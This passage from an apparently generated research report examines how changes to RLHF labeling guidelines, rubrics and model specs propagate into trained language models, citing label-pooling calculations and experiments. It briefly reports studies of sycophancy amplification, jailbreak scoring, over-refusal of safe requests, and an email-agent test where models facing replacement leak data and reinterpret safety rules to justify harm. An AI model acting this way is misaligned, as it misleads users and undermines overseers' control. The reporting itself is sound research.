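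| Training labels | Labelers choose A | Score gap | Odds of A after training | Model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old only | 80% | 1.39 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| New only | 30% | −0.85 | 0.18 to 1 | 16% |
| Pool | 60% | 0.41 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |

The pooled model in the last row paraphrases about two times in three, which matches neither guideline. Under the old rule it should almost always paraphrase, and under the new one it should usually quote. Its behavior still leans toward the old rule, which the company has withdrawn.

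In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) derived the same chain for labelers whose judgments shift under stress. If a fraction f of the labels comes from shifted conditions, and the shift changes the rate by δ, the pooled rate changes by f × δ. Here f is 0.4 and δ is −50 points, so the pooled rate falls by 20 points, from 80 to 60.

Their own example involves a much smaller shift in the labels, from 50 to 53 percent, which changes the score gap by only 0.12. The effect on the model's behavior depends on β. With β at 0.5, a model that started at 50 percent would give the favored answer 56 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, it would do so 77 percent of the time, a 27-point change in behavior from a 3-point change in the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that nobody has yet measured the size of the effect in real systems.

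If 60 percent of labelers sincerely prefer one answer, a developer may well want the model to amplify that preference and give the answer nearly every time. Amplification is a problem here because the 60 percent is an average of two rules and doesn't reflect anyone's preference.

A low β also makes the timing of a change hard to predict. With β at 0.1, the pooled model paraphrases 98 percent of the time, and the new guideline seems to have had no effect. The model starts paraphrasing less than half the time when old labels fall below 40 percent of the pool, because the pooled rate of labels favoring the paraphrase is then under 50 percent. If the old labels' share falls from 45 to 35 percent, the model goes from paraphrasing 73 percent of the time to 27 percent. An engineer could cause this drop months after the revision by adding a new batch of labels or deleting an old one, even if no decision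 made that week was about slurs.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, rearranged the formula for the best π so that the model's own probabilities replace the scores, then fitted those probabilities directly to the labels. For the pool above, DPO also gives 69 percent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that DPO inherits the problem of combining conflicting preferences.

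### The guideline version as hidden context

With more than two kinds of answer, pooling labels can produce stranger results than an average. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but that the reward model doesn't receive. Their examples include the labeler's identity, the date, and the objective the labeler was told to judge by.

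An unrecorded guideline version fits this definition because it affects which answer the labeler picks, but the reward model never receives it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise says that the rubric can be hidden context.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned scores rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that labelers prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. When labels come from several guideline versions, each of those probabilities is itself an average over the versions, weighted by how many labels come from each.

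Suppose the chatbot has four ways to handle the complaint, and labelers follow each guideline without error:

- Old guideline, best to worst: paraphrase, masked slur (a first letter and asterisks), refusal, full quotation.
- New guideline, best to worst: full quotation, masked slur, paraphrase, refusal.

This time 40 percent of the labels are old and 60 percent are new. The masked slur beats the paraphrase in 60 percent of comparisons, the quotation in 40 percent and the refusal in all of them, which gives it a Borda count of 67 percent. The quotation and the paraphrase each get 60 percent, and the refusal gets 13 percent. The masked slur therefore scores highest, although neither guideline ranks it first and most of the labels follow the new guideline, which ranks the full quotation first.

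Without refusals in the comparisons, the masked slur falls to 50 percent while the quotation stays at 60, so the quotation wins. Whether the model quotes the slur can therefore depend on whether labelers happened to compare refusals, which both guidelines rank below the masked slur. *AllotNet* (2026), a study of moral judgments about humanitarian aid, warns of the same problem when a single reward averages the views of many cultures, because the result could be a rule that none of them holds.

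The masked slur may be a sensible compromise, but nobody at the company chose it. A comparison label also doesn't record how serious a violation is. A guideline may treat one violation as grave and another as trivial, but each comparison adds the same one win and one loss.

The Borda result is a theorem that assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random from all the answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that real developers have a sparse sample of comparisons and a reward model that must generalize across prompts, which makes it harder to tell what rule the reward model follows. The exact ranking in the example is therefore less trustworthy than the broader point that a pool of labels can favor an answer no guideline favored.

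Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the idea on a public dataset from Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, labelers had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves together. They then had each model score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer higher.

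| Labels used | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with labelers on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined reward model, trained on labels made under two sets of instructions, scored between the other two on both measures, as the pooled example would suggest. The two halves also contain different conversations, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. No one revised a guideline in this case.

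### What a record of the version permits

It is generally impossible to separate the old labels from the new ones afterwards using pairwise choices alone. A rate of 60 percent could come from the mixture above, from an even mixture of 90 and 30 percent, or from one group of labelers who are divided 60 to 40. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that comparisons of two answers can't identify hidden types of labeler, and that this takes rankings of at least three. Adding a column for the guideline version would show which labels are old and which are new, with almost no extra work.

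With a column recording the guideline version behind each label, an engineer can train a separate reward model on each version's labels and see where their scores differ. The company can then have labelers redo only the old comparisons that the revision affects and keep the rest. If the old labels are too valuable to discard, it can train one model with shared parts and a small set of weights for each version. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method of this kind for individual labelers, which works because the data include their identities. Mathematically, the method could use guideline versions instead of labelers.

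Dates are a weaker substitute. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) simulated a sudden change of preferences by labeling the early part of a dataset with one reward model and the later part with another. Ordinary DPO treated the conflict as noise and learned the old preference when the change came late. The paper's remedy multiplies a label's weight by a number slightly below 1 for each step back in time. If that number is 0.95 and the change comes after 80 of 100 steps, the newest fifth of the labels carries nearly two-thirds of the weight. When the change was large and recent, this method predicted current preferences with accuracy up to 20 percentage points higher than ordinary methods.

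Discounting by age also reduces the weight of old labels on topics that no revision affected. This may do little harm, since the method matched ordinary DPO when preferences hadn't changed. But if some labelers adopted the new rule weeks after others, a label's date doesn't reliably show which version of the guidelines the labeler followed.

Son and colleagues also tried adding the time step to the prompt, which barely helped in a test with gradual change. This is only weak evidence against giving the reward model a version number as an input, because they tested on a time step that was absent from the training data, whereas a company would have plenty of training labels marked with the current version.

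Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to detect the problem in existing datasets that lack the column. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, and the range widens where labels conflict for reasons that aren't in the model's input. In one variant, the answers accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness labels, 77 percent on the harmlessness labels, and only 53 percent on the two combined. A drop like that would give an engineer reason to look for a second rule, but the engineer would have to identify the rule some other way.

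### Spread beyond the revised topic

So far the revision has changed only how the model handles slurs in complaints. It can also change behavior that neither guideline mentions, in two ways.

New labels can change how often a model's answers include a feature that the labels don't target. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that, at the ideal optimum, training makes a feature more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the starting model's answers, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The feature itself need not affect the reward. Suppose 70 percent of the starting model's paraphrases, but only 30 percent of its quotations, advise the user to keep the complaint civil. If the two kinds of answer are equally common, half of all answers include the advice. Training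 on the new labels raises the share of quotations to 84 percent, so the advice falls to 36 percent of answers even though no labeler voted against it.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. For each of many prompts, they had public reward models score 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the user's mistakes rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Lambert remarks that people often don't think to include biases like sycophancy in the criteria they give labelers.

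The other way starts in the reward model and can spread a change to new topics. Suppose the reward model has two features, "quotes the user's own slur" and "contains a slur". Every slur in the relabeled complaints is a quotation, so the two features always occur together. Fitting the labels requires a total bonus of 0.85 for answers that quote the slur, but any split of the bonus between the features fits equally well. If the reward model splits it evenly, an answer that introduces a slur the user didn't use scores 0.42 higher than before, although the new guideline still forbids it. With β = 0.5, a model that used to introduce such slurs in 5 percent of cases would do so in 11 percent.

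How the bonus is divided between the two features depends on which the network learns more easily. No theorem determines the split, so this step is an assumption about how models generalize. The company can narrow the possibilities by including comparisons that separate the two features, such as complaints in which one answer adds a slur that the user never typed. In a codebook, these are the cases just outside a category. Labelers who already know the rule may find them too obvious to label, but the reward model can learn the limits of the permission only from such comparisons.

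Experiments with other kinds of training offer some evidence that broad generalization is common. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on stories whose helpful character likes Latin and dislikes botany. The model's rate of choosing Latin tasks over botany tasks rose from 36 to 81 percent. It also chose Ancient Greek over zoology, neither of which appeared in the stories, 84 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for a model trained on stories with the opposite preference. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simple agents that learned to pursue one object then pursued others that shared some of its features, usually shape rather than color. Neither experiment used preference labels, so they make it plausible that the effects of a revised guideline would spread, but they don't show by how much.

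### What weakens the chain

A revision may affect too few comparisons to matter. If the reward model can distinguish complaints from other cases, their share of the dataset is unimportant, because the score gap depends on how often labelers choose the cautious answer within complaints. But if it groups complaints with nine times as many similar comparisons in which labelers still choose the cautious answer 80 percent of the time, the combined rate is 75 percent. The trained model then paraphrases 90 percent of the time instead of 94, a change hardly anyone would notice. A reward model with limited capacity may well group them this way, because training gives rare comparisons little weight.

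The result also depends on how often the starting model quotes slurs. The example assumed that it does so in half of complaints, and training on the new labels alone raises that to 84 percent. If it starts at 1 percent, the same training raises it to only about 5 percent. Labelers would also rarely get to compare a quotation with a paraphrase in that case, because developers prefer to collect labels on answers from their current models.

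Several rounds of training can undo this protection. If each round starts from the model the previous round produced, and labelers keep choosing quotations 70 percent of the time, the share of quotations grows from 1 percent to 5, then 23, then 62. Repeated rounds are normal. Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2.

Other training stages may also have more influence than preference labels. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on contested topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, mostly set those positions. One model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 points, with most of the change in the first tenth of that training. Later training on a standard preference dataset usually changed them less, because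 the chosen and rejected answers tended to express similar values.

Preference training can still change a model's values, though the size of the effect varies fairly widely. One preference method raised support for climate action by 27 points. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset whose chosen and rejected answers clearly differed in values, preference training could override what the model had learned in fine-tuning. A revised rule about slurs will produce such a contrast whenever labelers compare an answer that quotes a slur with one that paraphrases it, but the revision teaches the model nothing if both answers paraphrase.

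A later round of training may correct the change but may not restore the earlier behavior exactly. In the experiments on simple agents, reversing the order of two training stages could significantly change what the agents ended up pursuing, and values from the first stage could hinder the learning of new ones in the second, though language models may behave differently. Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct correction, which subtracts just enough from the score of answers with an unwanted feature to stop training from making that feature more common. They proved that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but someone must first notice the feature and build a reliable detector for it.

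## What happens to trained models when labeling instructions are changed?

The calculations in the previous section describe ideal training. Researchers have directly tested parts of the chain from labeling instructions to trained model in a few experiments. They changed what labelers read or had to answer, trained a model on each set of labels, and compared the results. The best-controlled experiments used older models that only sort items into categories. Fewer experiments used chat models, and most of those changed the written principles far more than an ordinary revision would.

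### Five versions of one labeling form

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, collected the 44,900 human ratings that Reiter and colleagues later compared with the labels of AI graders, and trained models on them. Kern and colleagues recruited 917 people in the United States and randomly assigned each of them to one of five versions of a form for labeling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions and examples. Only the layout and order of the questions differed:

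- Version A put both questions on one screen.
- Version B asked about hate speech on one screen and offensive language on the next, and version C reversed that order.
- Version D had people judge all their tweets (up to 50) for hate speech and then go through them again for offensive language. Version E reversed that order.

In each version, three people labeled each of the same 3,000 tweets. Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on each version's labels for 2,250 tweets and tested it on the other 750 against the labels from all five versions. They repeated the training ten times for each version and averaged the results. They report balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the group of tweets with the category and the group without it.

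| Version | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| B | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| C | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| D | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| E | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The share of hate speech labels ranged from 26.8 to 33.5 percent, although the definition never changed. The models' accuracy varied by at most 3.0 points, so a developer who compared only accuracy would probably conclude that the form made little difference.

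In individual predictions of offensive language, the model trained on version A agreed with the other four at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 to 0.75, while those four agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90. Each of the five models learned from different people's labels, so different labelers alone can't easily explain why the version A model differs from the rest. Putting both questions on one screen seems to have affected the model's predictions.

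For hate speech, no version stood out, and agreement between the models ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. Measuring how much of the remaining disagreement came from the form would require a second set of labels from new people using the same version of the form.

Some of the change in the labels did not reach the models. Kern and colleagues compared the most common hate speech label for each tweet across versions of the labeling form. These labels agreed at only 0.48 to 0.60, well below the agreement between the models' predictions, probably because training averaged out much of the noise in individual labels. The models also did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from the others, although they should have if each version had taught its model a clearly different rule.

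Kern and colleagues write that if every version of the form is equally valid, the form's effects amount to "researcher-induced concept drift". In this report's terms, this is codebook drift that occurs without anyone revising the definitions.

Guideline revisions can also change the definition that annotators apply. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists five choices that make a definition of hate speech broader or narrower: which groups count as targets, whether a socially dominant group is among them, who is speaking, how the text refers to the group, and what effects it might have. For instance, a rule that exempts people who reclaim a slur aimed at their own group depends on who is speaking. Changing the definition might affect more labels than moving a question to another screen, but the paper reports no experiment testing this.

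### Asking about features or about violations

In another experiment, *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) changed the question labelers were asked. It used four simple, invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a dog policy for an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

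One group of labelers marked which of three features each item had, without seeing the rule. Another group read the rule and judged whether each item broke it. An item breaks the rule if it has any of the three features, so the two methods should logically give the same verdicts. For each rule, the researchers used 2,000 items and collected 20 judgments per item from each group.

Items came out as violations more often when people marked features than when they judged violations directly. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling those judging directly what the judgments were about, for example that the clothes should suit an office or school, did not remove the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they have to declare a violation, because a wrong verdict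 could harm someone.

The difference carried over to models trained on the two sets of labels. Models trained on the feature labels found more violations and were worse at predicting the verdicts of people who had read the rule. This reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data. On forum comments, training a small model on verdicts instead of feature labels improved accuracy by 5.5 percent, while keeping the feature labels and switching to a larger model improved accuracy by only 2.1 percent.

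This comparison favors the models trained on verdicts because the test labels were also verdicts. It shows that the two questions produce different models, but not which question a company should ask.

A policy team might well see such a change as a simplification. Suppose it replaces "Does this answer break the slur rule?" with "Does this answer contain a slur that the user didn't type?" The rule is the same, and the new question is easier to answer. But if labelers behave like those in the experiment, more answers will count as violations, and the model will become more cautious. OpenAI made a somewhat similar change when it replaced its "potentially harmful" question with narrower ones, but labelers answering the old question weren't applying a stated rule with listed features, so it's hard to guess the direction of any effect.

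In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested how instructions affect comparisons, the kind of label usually used to train chatbots. Participants watched pairs of short drives in a simple grid-based game and chose the better one. A vehicle lost a point for every move, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. A participant could prefer the drive that collected more points or the one with better decisions, and these often differ. For example, a vehicle that has just picked up a coin may be heading away from the goal.

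People trained to use one of these standards followed it closely in their choices. Changing only the question also shifted choices, but the effect was statistically significant for only some standards and settings. The points stayed the same throughout, so the instructions changed how people turned points into a preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that such interventions can improve the reward function an algorithm learns from the choices.

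However, when people in a follow-up had to apply their training to a new kind of task, the effect disappeared for one of the standards, perhaps because the work was tiring. Labelers who learn a revised slur rule from workplace complaints may likewise fail to apply it to song lyrics.

Telling labelers what their labels are for can change the labels they give. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people sometimes overrode their own judgment when they believed their answers would train an AI system, because they wanted it to learn certain norms. Adding a sentence to a guideline about the purpose of the labels might therefore change some of them, even if the rules stay the same.

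### Two constitutions and one training recipe

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot using Constitutional AI. In this method, a language model compares answers according to a list of written principles, called the constitution, and these comparisons help train the chatbot. The constitution serves as the labeling guideline, and the language model is the labeler.

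Huang and colleagues trained one model on the constitution that Anthropic used for its Claude models and another on a constitution written with public input. For the second, 1,002 American adults proposed statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on each other's proposals. The researchers kept the statements with the broadest support until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. By their count, about half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described behavior to encourage more often than behavior to avoid.

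Everything else about the training was identical, including the prompts, the human feedback on helpfulness, the number of training steps and the random seeds. On general tests, the two models were hard to tell apart:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
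| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

An Elo score summarizes how often raters prefer one model to another. A gap of 22 points means that they prefer the higher-scoring model about 53 percent of the time, and this gap was only just statistically significant. (The paper's table labels that row "harmfulness", but in the text the researchers discuss it as harmlessness and treat a higher score as better.)

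More specific tests showed larger differences. The public model scored lower for social bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test that asks questions with too little context to answer and checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which fits the emphasis on accessibility. On political survey questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group of Americans, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often.

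The model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer some questions about factual controversies, such as whether the moon landing was faked. The public model answered that question by explaining at length why scientists believe the landing was real. Two of the researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so we can't tell from these examples how often the models diverge in ordinary use.

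It is hard to tell why the overall gap was so small. The two constitutions shared half their concepts, and the researchers trained both models on the same human feedback on helpfulness and the same set of harmful prompts. Some of the public principles may rarely have been relevant to those prompts. A principle about accommodating people with disabilities, for example, makes little difference when the model is choosing between two replies to a request for a weapon. The researchers also trained only one model per constitution, so some of the smaller gaps may be chance variation between training runs.

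Average scores are a poor way to detect the effect of a narrow revision. If the user types a slur in one of every thousand test conversations, a model could go from never repeating it to always repeating it, and the average would move by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) still described how well models trained with constitutions do this as an open question. It also summarized an earlier experiment in which Kundu and colleagues found that a few general principles about the good of humanity could make an assistant relatively harmless, while specific principles helped steer finer details of its behavior. Replacing a general principle with a specific one might therefore change how a model handles slurs but leave its overall safety score about the same.

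### Same rules, different explanations

More recent experiments are closer to a guideline revision. Some developers write a model spec, a document that describes how their model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns about a spec before it learns from examples. They generated many texts that discuss the spec, trained the model on those, and then trained it on conversations that demonstrate the intended behavior.

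A small demonstration used two specs that agreed on which cheeses to prefer but gave different reasons, affordability in one and American culture in the other. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model each learned about a different spec, then received identical training on conversations about cheese. The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transportation, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions. The examples were the same, so the difference must have come from the stated reasons.

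In the other experiment, the researchers wrote a spec with five rules and no explanations, then extended it in two ways, as a policy team might. One extension explained the values behind each rule, and the other, equally long, added detailed subrules. They trained Qwen models on each of the three specs with the same amount of text. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can do something harmful to prevent it, such as leaking data.

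Both extensions reduced harmful behavior. Li and colleagues also counted how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action:

| Spec | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with added subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with their reasons explained | 2% | 0% |

A company that added such explanations to its own document could truthfully say that no rule had changed, yet its next model might behave differently. Here the change was an improvement, but the cheese experiment shows that the choice of reasons also affects what the model values.

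These results depend on training the model on text about the spec. If only human labelers read the document, new explanations must change some of their choices to affect the model.

It isn't clear how strong such effects are in the largest models. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* applied much the same approach to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial Google model, using a short document listing desirable traits. It reports that the traits held up in situations quite unlike the training examples. This is good evidence that a written document can shape a large model, but the study didn't compare two versions of the document.

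OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three training runs. One included synthetic articles meant to encourage aligned behavior, one included articles meant to do the opposite, and a baseline had neither. On multiple-choice questions about AI systems with an opportunity to misbehave, the runs ranked as expected, with the baseline in the middle. The differences were smaller than in an earlier study by other researchers, where models trained on the two kinds of text gave aligned answers about 75 and 60 percent of the time, respectively. All three of OpenAI's runs scored much higher than that, so the articles may have had less room to affect the scores.

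Another approach is to compare finished models without retraining any. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined how twelve leading models handled requests that put two principles in conflict, and linked their disagreements to contradictions and ambiguities in the specs. This link is plausible, but models from different companies also differ in data, training and size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a spec's text.

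### Other ways to change the labels

Labels can also change because the company hires different people, uses another rating scale or settles disagreements differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues compared several of these changes in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025). They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then trained seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different selections of the ratings. An AI grader scored the trained models' answers, and the figures below are averages over the seven models.

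| What changed | Comparison | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity lower by 0.035 |
| Raters | Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness higher by 0.049 |
| Scale | Five points instead of two | Toxicity lower by 0.044 |
| Disagreements | All ratings instead of the majority's | Toxicity lower by 0.084 |
| Disagreements | All ratings instead of unanimous ones only | Toxicity lower by 0.203 |

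How the researchers handled disagreement apparently mattered more than whose ratings they used. The amount of data may explain part of this, because raters disagreed about roughly 85 percent of answers, so keeping only unanimous ratings discards most of the dataset. But quantity probably isn't the whole explanation, since averaging the ratings for each answer worked nearly as well as keeping all of them, and clearly better than using the majority rating.

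The comparison of scales also did not test a real change to the rating form. Everyone rated on a five-point scale, and the researchers merged or dropped ratings afterwards. People who see only two options might judge differently.

The experiment also bears on whether changes spread beyond the revised topic. Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as training on ratings of emotional awareness did (0.083). But differences between groups of raters did not detectably spread in this way, since models trained on women's toxicity ratings were about as emotionally aware as models trained on men's. Those differences may have had effects on emotional awareness that were too small to detect.

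A company can also change its labels by removing some of the labelers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that many preference labels don't reflect a real preference, because people answer questions even when they have no opinion. In one public dataset, the same person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

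Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of removing inconsistent labelers. They used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. For each person, the team measured how much the ratings varied within a topic, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. They then repeatedly drew five people at random, first from everyone and then only from the more consistent half, and recorded whether most of the five rated a prompt as harmful.

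In the main text, they write that filtering out inconsistent labelers flips the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. But in their appendix, verdicts flipped for 17 prompts (11.3 percent of 150) when they used only the consistent half of labelers, and for 11 (7.3 percent) when they used only the inconsistent half. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent, so the published figure may combine them by mistake. Filtering out inconsistent labelers leaves only the consistent half, so 11.3 percent is the better estimate if all 150 prompts are included.

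Even 11.3 percent is a large change for a step that many people would call quality control. The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average, so a company that removed the others would make its labels stricter without changing its guideline.

The figure probably overstates what would happen in ordinary data, because nearly two-thirds of the prompts were deliberately chosen from the middle of the harm range, where verdicts change easily. The measure of consistency is also debatable. A topic such as self-harm includes both dangerous requests and requests for help, so a labeler who distinguishes between them looks less consistent than one who rates them all at 90. Some of the people removed may therefore have been the more careful labelers.

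Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on either set of labels, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their other results give some idea of how much labels vary even when the guidelines stay the same. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

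We can't use these studies to rank guideline revisions against other causes of change in trained models. The studies used different tasks and measures, and a revision can be as small as one example or as large as a new definition of harm. Balagopalan and colleagues come closest to a common scale, since they compared the effects of a changed question, noisy labels, lost data and a different model on the same task.

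### The experiment that nobody has published

No published study appears to have had people label the same answers under successive versions of a company's real guideline, then retrained a large chat model on each set of labels. Companies have what they need to do this, but outsiders rarely have the old guidelines, and few could afford the training.

Revising labeling guidelines can probably change a model, since models changed in experiments where researchers altered a question, a constitution or the reasons for a rule. But the sizes of those changes can't be used to predict the effect of another revision. A classifier learns to predict labels, so if a revision raises the share of examples labeled as violations by 15 percentage points, the share the classifier predicts should rise by roughly as much. A chat model's behavior also depends on the training penalty β and on how often the starting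 model already gives the newly favored answer, so the same shift in labels can have a large effect or almost none.

The human labels in these studies also came mostly from people recruited online for short tasks. Professional labelers get more training and can ask questions, so they might follow a revised rule more closely, but they might also be more likely to keep habits from the old one.

To run the missing experiment, a company would need to train at least three models: one on the original labels, one on labels made under the revised guideline, and one on new labels made under the old guideline. The third model would serve as a baseline, since relabeling the same answers may change a model's behavior somewhat even when the guideline stays the same.

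## Do written principles and AI graders remove the problem?

An AI grader can relabel a set of answers under a new guideline much faster and more cheaply than people can, and the developer knows exactly which text the grader received. The problems described so far include old labels left in the pool, tired labelers, and rules that exist only in a chat room, and AI graders solve some of these. But a grader may keep applying the old rule after the text has changed, and some training methods now let software rewrite the rubric while the model is still learning from it.

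### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) made an early and detailed case for AI graders by describing their problems with human labels. They wrote that safety data can become outdated as safety guidelines evolve, and that fixing it often means relabeling or collecting new data. Vague instructions also led some labelers, when ranking answers to requests about self-harm, to favor answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users outside the US.

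Their method breaks a safety policy into small true-or-false statements called propositions, and works like this:

1. Researchers write propositions about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". The paper lists 21.
2. Ranking rules set out which combinations are better for each type of request. If the model should refuse, a short apology with a plain refusal is ideal, a refusal that scolds the user ranks lower, and an answer with the forbidden content ranks lowest.
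3. An AI grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an answer.
4. A formula multiplies these probabilities by weights and adds the result to the score from an ordinary reward model, which learned from human judgments of helpfulness.

In symbols,

total reward = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where r is the ordinary reward model's score, each φ (phi) is a probability from the grader, and each w is a weight. (The formula also includes a few probabilities for whole combinations, such as "ideal".) To find the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to each prompt. A fitting procedure then adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, each better answer beat each worse one by at least 1 point. This takes a few minutes on a laptop. People labeled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's prompts.

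The slur rule shows how this could override old labels. Suppose the ordinary reward model learned from labels made under the old rule and scores the paraphrase 1.39 higher than the full quotation, as in the earlier example. The company keeps those labels but adds the proposition "quotes the user's own slur", and the grader gives it a probability of 0.90 for the quotation and 0.05 for the paraphrase. For the quotation to score 1 point higher overall, the proposition must add 2.39 points more to the quotation's score than to the paraphrase's. The probabilities differ by 0.85, so the proposition's weight must be 2.81. If β is 0.5 and the model initially gives both answers equally often, training raises the share of quotations to 88 percent.

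Mu and colleagues tried something similar with a reward model trained on outdated safety labels. Adding the rule-based reward made the resulting chatbot safer and reduced its refusal rate on safe requests by about 10 percentage points. But the old labels still affect the total reward, and they alone determine the score on anything the propositions don't cover.

In the main test, researchers who knew the policy well judged answers from three models:

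| Training | No unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 averages the first two columns and falls sharply when either is low. The model trained on human safety labels was the safest, but it refused 15 percent of safe requests. F1 gives both kinds of error equal weight, so a company that worried more about unsafe answers might still prefer the model trained on human labels.

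An earlier version of the human-label model had refused every safe request in the test set. The researchers had asked labelers to collect varied answers but hadn't specified how many safe requests should include a refusal as a bad example. Only a third included one, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The researchers had to add refusals by hand and train again. These safety labels made up only 1 percent of the reward model's data, but the gap in the instructions had a large effect on the chatbot. Rule-based rewards avoid this particular problem because the grader penalizes an unwanted refusal whenever the model produces one.

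### Rubrics in newer training methods

More recent methods often use a separate rubric for each prompt, written by a language model. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used such rubrics to train an open model to write long research reports. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used them for video scripts, and several of the researchers work in the Alibaba unit that develops the Qwen models. These papers show what developers can do and are trying out, but not how any company trains its main products.

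Rubrics also vary in how much they leave to the grader. Mu and colleagues criticized the broad principles used in Constitutional AI, such as choosing the less harmful response, because the grader has to decide what counts as harmful. Collective Constitutional AI, covered in the previous section, used similar principles. A narrow proposition leaves the grader less to decide, but someone has to think of it before the grader can apply it.

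### A grader may keep applying the old definition

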